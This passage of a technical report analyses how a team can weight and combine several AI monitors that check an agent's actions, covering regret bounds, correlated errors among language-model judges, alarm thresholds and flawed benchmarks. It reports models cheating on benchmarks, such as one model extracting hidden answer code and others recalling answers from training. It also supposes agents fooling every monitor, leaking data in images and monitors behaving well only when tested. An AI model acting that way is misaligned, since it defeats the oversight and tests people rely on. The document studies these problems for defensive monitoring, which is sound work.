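The team has to estimate the error rates needed for these weights. Liu and Etesami estimate them during voting in *Online Mixture of Experts* (NeurIPS 2025). They observe that methods such as EXP4 approach the performance of the best single expert, even when a committee could do better, so they measure the team's regret against the best committee. Every expert's answer is scored in each round, which this report calls full feedback and they call "full bandit feedback".

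One of the paper's two algorithms gives every member of the committee one vote. It starts with all the experts and keeps a confidence interval for the accuracy of each. When the intervals show that some experts are weaker than others, it removes the weaker ones if it calculates that the committee would do better without them. The search is manageable because the best equal-vote committee always consists of the K most accurate experts, for some K. In the example with independent errors, K is 1, since the strong monitor alone has an error rate of 5.0 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the top three and 6.8 percent for all four. The regret is at most of order N · ln T/ε², where N is the number of experts and ε is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two.

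The other algorithm recalculates the best unequal weights in each round, using optimistic estimates of each expert's accuracy. Its regret is at most of order √(NT · ln T). With nine language models and about 10,000 rounds of school mathematics problems, it reached 92.7 percent accuracy, compared with 60.4 percent for a general bandit method. With five models on yes-or-no questions, it reached 73.5 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for the bandit method. These comparisons don't show how much voting improves on the best single model.

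Liu and Etesami assume that experts err independently, but argue that their guarantees still hold when errors are correlated because the algorithms use only each expert's separate accuracy. This is true of regret as they define it, but their formula for a committee's accuracy multiplies the separate accuracies together. For the three identical monitors and the strong one, it gives the weighted vote an accuracy of 96.8 percent, when the true accuracy is 80 percent. An algorithm can therefore have low regret by this formula and still choose a committee that is less accurate than its best member.

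### How often language models err together

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the correlation between models well above the 0.11 at which the weighted vote stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other. A hundred people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, the average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

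k / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

For k = 9 the formula gives 2.2, and adding more similar judges cannot raise the number above 1/r, or 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time.

Other work compares votes with the best single model. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-member juries from five small models and had them judge whether answers were correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions.

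| Accuracy (%) | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main dataset | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Kohli, same task, other sentences | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| *SLMJury*, best of ten juries | 89.55 | 89.61 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 90.5 | 84.3 |

On the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but models that erred on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. In Kohli's experiments, weighting votes by accuracy, or by a standard statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

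The best single model has an advantage in this table because it was chosen using the same answers it is scored on. A team that doesn't know which model is best may still gain from voting, because a vote usually beats the average member.

Using different companies' models doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses is better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, the correlation was only 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This fits the earlier finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*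 that more accurate models share more errors.

The leading models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the small models (0.07). Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did best, with 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 for those three. A weaker monitor can therefore improve the combined result when it errs on different cases, but the team has to test this on its own data.

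The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, this average can fall while the majority vote gets worse. They suggest choosing a voting rule with a small set of trusted labels. With 100 labels on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure chose a plain majority every time.

None of these experiments tests monitors of agents' actions, where harm is rarer and someone may be trying to avoid detection, so correlation could be lower or higher. A team can estimate the correlation from its reviewed actions, but the estimate may be too low if the reviewer is a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it makes the same mistakes.

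### Pooling probabilities

A monitor's probability gives the team more information than a verdict does. The mixtures in earlier sections are linear pools, or weighted averages of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool instead averages the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, by Neyman and Roughgarden, gives an example with forecasts of 0.1 percent and 50 percent. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 25 percent and the logarithmic pool about 3 percent.

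The logarithmic pool treats an extreme forecast as strong evidence. This is sensible if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.1 percent happen once in a thousand times. When harm is rare, the choice of pool can decide whether the team raises an alarm. Suppose three monitors give an action a 0.1 percent probability of being harmful, which is the overall rate of harmful actions, and the fourth gives it 60 percent.

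| Method | Combined probability | Flag at 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 15% | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.6% | No |
| Adding each monitor's evidence to the overall rate | 60% | Yes |

In the last row, evidence is the difference between a monitor's log odds and the log odds of the overall rate. The three monitors that report the overall rate provide no evidence either way, so if the fourth is calibrated, 60 percent is the right answer. The logarithmic pool averages the fourth monitor's evidence with three zeros. But if all four monitors report 60 percent because they detected the same clue, adding their evidence counts the clue four times and gives a probability close to 100 percent, while both pools correctly stay at 60 percent. Weighted votes also add evidence, so shared errors distort them in the same way.

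Under log loss, the linear pool's regret against monitor i is at most ln(1/πᵢ), whatever the monitors report. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the logarithmic pool can have no such general guarantee. If a monitor with half the weight assigns almost zero probability to what then happens, the pool does too, and its loss can be so large that the team never offsets it.

They therefore assume that every forecaster is calibrated. Their algorithm then learns weights for the logarithmic pool, and its expected regret against the best fixed weights grows only slightly faster than √T. The result still holds if forecasters understate probabilities by up to a constant factor. An agent that can make one monitor confidently wrong would break even this weaker assumption, so the linear pool is safer when someone may try to fool the monitors.

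### Setting the alarm threshold

If the combined score is not calibrated, the team has to set the threshold from labelled data instead of flagging everything above 1 percent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) does this with a method called risk control. Its monitor reads a model's output as it appears, gives each step a safety score and raises an alarm at the first score below a threshold λ.

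A long output has many chances to trigger an alarm. If each of 50 harmless steps independently had a 1 percent chance, the whole output would have a 39 percent chance. The method therefore counts errors per output. To limit the false alarm rate to ε, the team runs the monitor on n harmless outputs and chooses the highest λ for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

To limit the miss rate instead, it uses n harmful outputs and chooses the lowest λ for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. Both guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets, if the calibration data and later outputs come from the same source. A stricter guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, but needs more data.

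Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with a more complex one that trains a separate classifier for each step and runs a sequential statistical test. On mathematics problems, the complex monitor caught more wrong solutions, but much later than the simple one, which raised its alarms about halfway through the solution. Both depended on good scores. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, no monitor caught more than 80 percent of the harmful ones. On another dataset, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, they caught nearly all. When the researchers replaced a separate scoring model with the generating model's own token probabilities, detection fell from over 90 percent to about 50 percent at a false alarm rate near 30 percent.

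Those false alarm rates are far above D's 0.5 percent, and wrong solutions were common. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 10 percent of the problems and the other model on 74 percent. When harm is rare, the limit on false alarms is still easy to get because harmless actions are plentiful, but the limit on misses is hard to get because harmful examples are scarce. If the team has 10 harmful examples and its monitor catches them all, the smallest ε the formula allows is 1/11, or 9 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the team can only say that the monitor misses fewer than 26 percent of harmful actions. A limit of 5 percent at that confidence takes 59 harmful examples without a miss, and the team would have to label about 59,000 random actions to find that many. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that such minimum sample sizes were known in statistics before anyone monitored language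 models.

The team could write harmful examples itself, but the guarantee would then apply only to actions like those. The guarantee also applies only to the score the team calibrated. If Hedge later changes a pool's weights, the same λ can produce a different miss rate, so the team should keep the alarm's weights fixed until it can recalibrate.

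## Where the prior comes from and what justifies it

Every regret bound so far takes the team's prior weights as given. A team with labelled records from earlier work can calculate these weights by treating past errors as if they came from early rounds of the same game and counting them less than new errors.

### From past records to weights

Suppose the team kept the labels for 400 actions by an older agent that mostly wrote code. A made 24 errors on them, B made 32 and C made 56. D did not exist yet, and the team has since deleted the actions themselves, so it can't run D on them. B and C use the same base model, while A comes from a different family. The team then

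1. gives each family with a record an equal share and divides that share among the family's members, so that near-copies don't gain weight by being numerous;
2. multiplies each monitor's share by exp(−η · d · past errors), where the discount d says how much an old action counts compared with a new one;
3. rescales the results to add up to 0.96 and gives every monitor a further 0.01 as a minimum weight.

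The table uses η = 0.105 and d = ¼. Only differences in errors affect the result, so the third row shows errors relative to A. B's 8 extra errors count as 2, which multiplies its share by 0.81, and C's 32 extra errors count as 8, which multiplies its share by 0.43.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 400 old actions | 24 | 32 | 56 | no record |
| Family share | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
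| After the discounted errors | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.108 | 0 |
| Rescaled to 0.96 | 0.592 | 0.240 | 0.128 | 0 |
| With the minimum weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A's large weight comes more from the family rule than from its record. A would get 0.49 with the family rule alone and 0.44 with its record alone. A family name can be a poor guide to which models err together, so the team should check how often B and C share errors before relying on the family rule.

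The size of the discount is also a judgement. If old actions counted in full, the weights would be 0.79, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.01, and the regret limit against B would rise from 26 to 30 errors. The old record is misleading in this example, because B goes on to make fewer errors than A. A team with labels from two older projects can check how much of a monitor's lead on the first carried over to the second. If monitors that led by ten errors on the first project led by two or three on the same number of actions in the second, it is reasonable to count each old action as a quarter of a new one.

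The formula assumes that A, B and C judged the same actions. If they judged different ones, the team can multiply each monitor's error rate by the same number of actions. But it should then use a lower discount, because one monitor may have had actions that were easier to judge.

Reserving 4 percent of the total for the minimum weight worsens any monitor's guarantee by at most 0.4 errors and keeps the guarantee against D finite.

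Keeping the old actions would have helped much more than adjusting the formula. Suppose the team could run D on them and D made 16 errors. With three families at one third each, the same steps would give D a weight of 0.43, and the regret limit against it would fall from 57 errors to 21.

### When benchmark scores mislead

A team with no records of its own may base its prior on public benchmarks. If a benchmark's tasks merely differ from the team's work, the team can give the scores less weight. But less weight doesn't correct the bias if a benchmark inflates some candidates' scores more than others', and recent audits have found both problems.

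SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding models since 2024, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that weren't in the description.

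There are 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the full set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

Some models had also seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes to identify a parameter the tests required. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some problems.

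OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3 percent means 587 tasks passed, but even on the lower count of broken tasks only 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. Some tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed, and on others a model had to guess or remember requirements that the prompt left out.

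OpenAI has a commercial interest in how these benchmarks rank models. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

These defects matter a great deal if a team converts scores into weights. Suppose model X scores 80 percent on 500 problems and model Y scores 75 percent. At η = 0.105, counting X's lead of 25 problems in full would give X 14 times Y's weight, while counting it at a tenth would give X 1.3 times Y's weight. But if X had memorised the answers to those 25 problems, counting the lead at any fraction above zero would still favour X for no good reason. A team that suspects this can instead cap the benchmark's influence. If the benchmark can change the ratio of two weights by at most a factor of two, it can add no more than 6.6 errors to any candidate's regret limit.

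The treatment of cheating can change a result even more. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

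| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both, so Sol's rank depends on the scoring rule. A team that needs working code should count an exploit as a failure, though the upper end of that estimate's interval is still eight times the lower end.

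A single discount for all models is also unfair if some cheat more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety. The cheating rate was 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, the next most honest model, and 78 percent for Grok. A team shouldn't simply subtract these rates from other scores, because how often a model cheats may depend on how the task is worded. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour, and METR also believes that wording affects it.

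Strong coding scores may be weak evidence of monitoring ability, because monitoring relies more on judgement. In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

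Naam makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. If he is right, forecasts based on those horizons are unreliable. But a prior only compares candidates, so an overstatement equal for all of them would not change their order.

### History as one more candidate

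A prior weight is a single number, so it can't show that a monitor was good on code and poor on web browsing. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of history to build an additional candidate. It combines five systems that forecast temperatures over India. A neural network first trains on forecasts and observed temperatures from 2019 to 2022 to learn which systems to favour in which conditions. The network's forecast then joins the other five, and an online algorithm weights all six through 2024 and 2025.

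Their algorithm uses exponential weights with a uniform prior over every possible mixture of the candidates, instead of one weight per candidate. Its regret against the best fixed mixture is at most

((b − a)(N − 1)/2) · ln T + a constant,

where N is the number of candidates and temperatures lie between a and b. Adding the network raises N from five to six, which increases the first term by a quarter.

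The error score in the next table is measured in kelvins and compares a whole probability distribution with the temperature that occurred. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on the five systems | 0.699 |
| Best single system | 0.583 |
| Trained network alone | 0.541 |
| Online mixture of the five systems | 0.515 |
| Online mixture with the trained network added | 0.503 |

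The network reduced the error of the online mixture by about 2 percent. When Dhanuka and colleagues added a different trained model, MoWE, the error stayed at 0.515. So past data can help in this form, but the gain was small and depended on which trained model they added. The test also covered only one variable in one region.

The team could train a classifier, H, on its old labels to give its own verdict based on the type of action and the monitors' verdicts. If H starts with 10 percent of the weight and the four monitors share the rest equally, the regret limit is 27 errors against each monitor and 35 against H. When the weights were based on the history, the limits ranged from 18 errors against A to 57 against D.

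If the old agent's work turns out to be a bad guide, H loses its weight, and including it has added only one error to the limit against each monitor. Doubtful history is therefore safer to use in H than in the weights. However, A no longer gets a head start, and H may not have enough data to learn from, since the 400 labels include only a few dozen errors by each monitor.

### Candidates that shade their reports

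The candidates discussed so far have no stake in their own weights. Human forecasters may well have one, and so may a vendor whose income depends on how often a team uses its monitor. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies experts who report whatever probability will give them the most influence in the next round. One of its examples is FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls and publicly scored the pollsters. Pollsters with better scores tended to have more influence.

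A proper loss rewards honesty if an expert cares only about its own expected loss. An expert that wants a large share of the weight also benefits when its rivals do badly. Suppose four forecasters have equal weights, and the rule multiplies each weight by 1 − η × squared error before rescaling. Three of them say that an event has no chance of happening, while the fourth believes that its chance is 50 percent. If the event happens, the other three lose weight, so whatever weight the fourth keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The fourth therefore gains by reporting a chance above 50 percent. Its best report is 56 percent when η = 0.5 but only 51 percent when η = 0.105, so slow learning leaves little reason to misreport.

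The Weighted-Score Update (WSU), the main algorithm in the paper, removes this incentive by changing the shares directly:

new share = share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)).

The idea comes from betting schemes in which each forecaster stakes a fraction of its wealth and gets back more if it beats the average. The new shares already add up to 1, so there is no rescaling step that an expert could exploit. An expert's expected share falls linearly as its expected loss rises, and under a proper loss, honest reporting minimizes that expected loss.

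With equal starting weights on K experts, the regret of WSU is at most 2√(T ln K). For four monitors and 1,000 actions, that is 74 errors, compared with a limit of 26 for Hedge. The proof also works with an unequal prior if ln(1/πᵢ) replaces ln K before η is chosen. With the same η as for equal weights, regret under the team's prior is at most 51 errors against A and 161 against D.

Under bandit feedback, Freeman and colleagues mix a small uniform share into the selection probabilities, so every candidate keeps a minimum chance of being used throughout the run. With four candidates and 1,000 tasks, their formula sets this minimum at 2.8 percent. But regret can now grow as T^⅔, where T is the number of tasks, and the upper bound for 1,000 tasks is 892 errors, which is too high to be useful to the team.

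Both algorithms assume that experts look only one round ahead. Under a third, ELF-X, honest reporting is also the best strategy for experts that plan further ahead. Each round, ELF-X holds a lottery that more accurate experts are more likely to win, and it follows the expert with the most wins so far. Freeman and colleagues have no proof that its regret grows more slowly than T. In their examples, an expert that plans ahead could gain only a negligible amount by misleading WSU, so they expect WSU to be the better choice in practice.

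The researchers tested the algorithms on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people gave probabilities for American football results. The 2018–2019 season had 267 games and 15,702 participants, of whom 302 forecast every game. From these, they drew ten groups of each size they tested and ran every algorithm 50 times per group. WSU had almost the same regret as the standard rule in the example above, although Hedge did better than both when it averaged the forecasts. The bandit version was only slightly worse than EXP3.

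Every algorithm received the same forecasts, so the experiment measures how much worse the honest rule performs when forecasters don't change their behaviour. It can't show whether they would report more honestly under WSU.

The incentive guarantee also applies only after the team has set its starting weights. If the team bases the prior on test results that vendors supply, a vendor can gain weight by choosing favourable tests. The team avoids this by running the old actions itself.

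### Meta-induction

Anyone who relies on past records, benchmarks or updates assumes that past success is worth following. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can show this without circular reasoning, because any evidence that the past is a good guide is itself evidence from the past.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers Hume's problem of induction with a regret bound. Ordinary induction predicts events from earlier events. Schurz's *meta-induction* follows whichever prediction methods have succeeded so far, whatever they are based on. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz give a simple version in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring*. It starts with a plain average of all the methods, then weights each method in proportion to its lead over the meta-inductive rule itself. A method gets no weight while it is behind the rule. If the rule's total loss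 on the team's 1,000 actions is 65, then B, with 60 errors, leads it by 5 and D, with 40, leads it by 25, so B gets one sixth of the weight and D gets five sixths.

With n methods and t rounds, this rule's average success per round is at most √(n/t) below the best method's. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex in the prediction, the bound holds for any sequence of events, including one that follows a law, changes its pattern or comes from an adversary.

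Schurz argues in two steps. First, by the theorem, no available method can do better than meta-induction in the long run by more than a vanishing amount per round, in any world. Someone who has no idea whether the future will resemble the past can therefore use meta-induction without losing anything in the long run. Second, methods that extrapolate from experience have so far predicted better than rivals such as astrology, so meta-induction now favours them. This second step relies on the past, but the argument isn't circular, because the theorem already provides a reason to follow the record.

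Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also show that the guarantee has to be about overall success. Suppose monitors sort actions into harmless, careless and malicious, and the team weights them separately for each category. One monitor has a perfect record on "careless" and another on "malicious". If each gives its own category a probability of 1, the combined probabilities add up to 2. Rescaling them to add up to 1 can lose the guarantee. The solution is to give each method a single weight based on its average loss over all the categories. The combined prediction's average loss then approaches that of the best method, but some method may still be better at spotting malicious actions.

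### Objections to the argument

The *no-free-lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, appear to contradict Schurz. If a monitor or rule gives yes-or-no verdicts, and all possible sequences of labels count equally, then every method averages 500 errors in 1,000 actions, whether or not it follows the record.

Both results are true. A given monitor makes 400 errors or fewer on less than one sequence in a billion, so the sequences on which following the record helps a lot hardly affect the average. But counting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that every label is a fair coin toss, so that no record can help anyone predict the next label. That assumption is at least as strong as the one Hume questioned. The tie between methods also depends on the loss. Under squared error, a constant score of ½ loses 250 on every sequence, while a monitor that outputs only 0 or 1 loses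 500 on average.

A better comparison is between two teams with the same prior, one that updates its weights and one that draws from its starting weights for the whole run. In the regret bound for mixtures, the KL divergence of the prior from itself is zero, which leaves only the horizon term, so updating can add at most ηT/8, or 13 errors, on any sequence of 1,000 actions. In the running example, the team that never updates expects 77.4 errors and the team that updates expects between 68.5 and 72.2. Over 10,000 actions with the same error rates, updating would prevent at least 300 errors. Someone who thinks one monitor could be much better than the others has good reason to risk 13 extra errors.

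But the simple rule's guarantee can be too weak over the long run. For four monitors and 1,000 actions, √(n/t) is 6.3 percentage points, or 63 errors. Adding these to D's 40 errors gives a limit of 103, while A, the team's established monitor, makes 80 alone. The simple rule therefore isn't guaranteed to beat A. Hedge with equal starting weights is, because its limit is 66 errors.

The theorem also covers only methods whose predictions the chooser can see. If another company has a better monitor, the team's regret doesn't include a comparison with it. Meta-induction gives the team a reason to prefer the best available method, but no reason to think that method is good.

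In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concludes that the argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, with two qualifications. It needs the factual premise that some recognisable scientific method has been clearly more successful than its rivals. It also justifies using that method only for now, since a different method may lead after the next round. Likewise, a good record for D supports giving D a large weight while labels keep coming. If the team stops labelling and uses D permanently, the bound does not cover what happens afterwards.

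Sterkenburg's remaining challenge is that Schurz's theorem assumes a fixed list of methods, but people keep inventing new ones, so the argument needs a form of optimality that allows the pool to grow. The rules for newcomers described earlier partly provide this. If one new monitor arrived on each of 1,000 actions and each got an equal share on arrival, a team that draws a monitor could limit its regret against each one, from its arrival onwards, to 59 errors. Regret per round still shrinks towards zero as long as the logarithm of the number of candidates grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so a pool that doubled every round would grow too fast.

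None of this justifies a particular prior, because no theorem determines which monitor's guarantee matters most. The part based on old errors is the best justified, because those errors are also a record of how the monitors performed. If the team had counted the 400 old actions in full and treated them as the first rounds, the regret bound would have covered all 1,400 actions together. But the team chose to count an old action as a quarter of a new one, give families equal shares and give an untested monitor 1 percent.

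Those decisions may be sensible, but they depend on the team's knowledge of its work, and another team could reasonably choose differently. The mathematics can't prove the decisions right, but it does limit the harm from wrong ones, because every monitor has some weight.

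## What a regret bound does not protect against

Low regret doesn't guarantee few errors when even the best monitor is poor. Suppose the agent can leak data inside image files, and none of the four monitors opens images. If the agent does this in 200 of the next 1,000 actions, all four monitors miss every leak, and the team's regret doesn't change. To promise few total errors, the team needs separate evidence that at least one monitor makes few errors.

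### One disaster among many small errors

The proof of the basic bound requires a ceiling on losses, and a high ceiling makes the bound useless. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a disaster, such as the agent deleting a customer's only backups, has a loss of 10,000. With four equally trusted monitors, 1,000 actions and the best learning rate, raising the ceiling from 1 to 10,000 raises the limit on regret from 26 to 263,000, equivalent to 26 disasters. Over a million actions, the limit on regret per action falls to about a thirtieth of its value at 1,000 actions, but the limit on total regret rises to the equivalent of 833 disasters.

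The version of the bound that grows with the best monitor's own losses is tighter, but it can still allow regret equal to the loss from several disasters. If D makes 40 ordinary errors and causes no disasters, this version limits regret to the loss from 2.8 disasters with equal starting weights, or 9.2 if D starts with 1 percent of the weight. Even for a monitor that never errs, the limit falls below the loss from one disaster only if that monitor starts with more than 61 percent of the weight.

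A better proof would not help much. Suppose the first action is disastrous and only D flags it. A team that draws from its prior lets the action through with probability 0.99, for an expected loss of 9,900. The update then moves almost all the weight to D, but the backups are already gone. No update rule can prevent this, because the team has not seen any losses when it decides on the first action.

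Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that the usual goal of slowly growing regret rests on the implicit assumption that catastrophe is impossible. They give each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these probabilities over the whole run. An extra risk that averages 0.1 percent per action looks negligible, but over 1,000 actions it produces a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. They therefore require the total extra risk, not just the average, to approach zero as the run gets longer.

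### Losses that depend on earlier choices

Regret counts each monitor's losses on the actions that actually occurred. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how misleading this can be when an adversary reacts to the chooser's decisions. In a version of their example, the agent finds out which monitor checked its first action. If it was A, the agent learns how to fool all four monitors, and every monitor errs on every later action. Otherwise, no monitor ever errs.

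A team that draws from its prior picks A with probability 0.60, so it expects 599 errors in 1,000 actions. Its regret is zero because the four monitors' losses are always equal, but it would have made no errors if it had used D from the start.

*Policy regret* measures this difference. It is the team's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had used one candidate throughout and the agent had reacted to that choice. In the example, it is 599. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every reactive adversary. The adversary only has to set the same trap around a candidate that the algorithm is likely to use first.

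Ordinary regret can even favour a harmful choice. Suppose using a lax monitor leads the agent to behave in ways that every monitor misses. The other monitors' records then get worse too, so the team's regret stays low while it uses the lax monitor. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

EXP3, the bandit version of exponential weights, can also do badly without any trap in the first round. An adversary can copy the algorithm's calculations and set each model's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will use it. With four models, the probabilities settle at a quarter each, and the team keeps losing about 0.25 per task. If the team had always used the same model, the adversary's copy of EXP3 would have given that model a shrinking probability, and therefore a shrinking loss.

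There is a remedy if the agent reacts only to the team's last m choices. The team divides the run into blocks of τ actions, uses one monitor for each whole block, and updates the weights with the block's average losses. Most of each block then shows how the agent behaves when the team sticks with one monitor. If R(J) is the ordinary regret bound for J rounds, policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

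With four equally trusted monitors, m = 10 and the best block length, the regret bound for 10,000 actions is about 1,840 errors. Using A throughout would lead to only 400 more errors than using D, if both keep their usual error rates. The bound becomes smaller than this gap between A and D only at around a million actions. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose developers retrain it on everything the monitors have ever flagged, since such an agent can react to choices made long ago.

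The team can't calculate policy regret from its logs, because the logs don't show what the agent would have done under another monitor. The team could estimate the regret by running separate copies of the agent, each with a different monitor from the start.

### Candidates that behave differently under test

A candidate can also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose D is a language model that can tell labelled trials from real work. In 1,000 trial actions it makes no errors, while A, B and C make 80, 60 and 100. With equal starting weights and η = 0.105, D ends the trial with 99.8 percent of the weight. If the team then stops labelling, D keeps that weight however it behaves. Even if the team keeps labelling, D can make 60 more errors than B before their weights are equal.

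Some AI systems seem able to recognise tests, though a keyword filter cannot. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies in which systems detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, and one suggesting that a system might even detect training. This evidence concerns AI models in general, so it doesn't show how often a model used as a monitor would behave this way.

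The team can make tests harder to recognise by choosing at random which actions to label, after the monitors have given their verdicts. Then nothing about an action reveals whether a reviewer will look at it. But this does not protect against a monitor that fails only on a kind of action that has not come up yet.

### Can average guarantees prevent failures after deployment?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a regret bound does not cover a change between testing and deployment, even though it holds for any sequence of inputs. The bound applies to average performance over a long run in which the system keeps learning from its errors. If developers train a system and then deploy it, the system can do arbitrarily badly until it gets corrective data. If the failure is catastrophic, that data generally comes too late.

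One reply is to use up the regret before deployment. If total regret can never exceed about √T, testers could provoke errors until they reach that limit, leaving almost no room for regret afterward. Christiano accepted the logic but thought the plan infeasible, because testers would have to know the exact limit and find every mistake the system could make. In the running example with equal starting weights, the limit is 26 errors, and the team's expected regret after 1,000 actions is between 12 and 15. The bound therefore allows at least 11 more errors, even on the most dangerous actions.

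Christiano's idea was to apply the average guarantee to a system that tests another system. If the tester performs badly 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of the tests are wasted, but the tested system does not necessarily fail on 10 percent of its inputs. Repeating the tests could then turn the tester's good average performance into protection against the tested system's worst failures.

A critic pointed out that a tester whose regret was 1,000 below its limit could fail 1,000 tests in a row. Christiano answered that developers could run 1,001 tests, which would probably be a tiny fraction of all the training. The critic also worried that the failures still allowed by the limit could happen after deployment, when people might be too slow to correct fast AI systems. Christiano agreed that this could happen with any machine learning system. He hoped to reduce the human part of the training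 to small, simple questions or remove it altogether, and put the chance of success above 50 percent if his wider approach to training worked at all.

The proposal depends on at least one candidate tester being good at finding failures. If every candidate misses the same kind of failure, running 1,001 tests is no more likely to find it than running one.

### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

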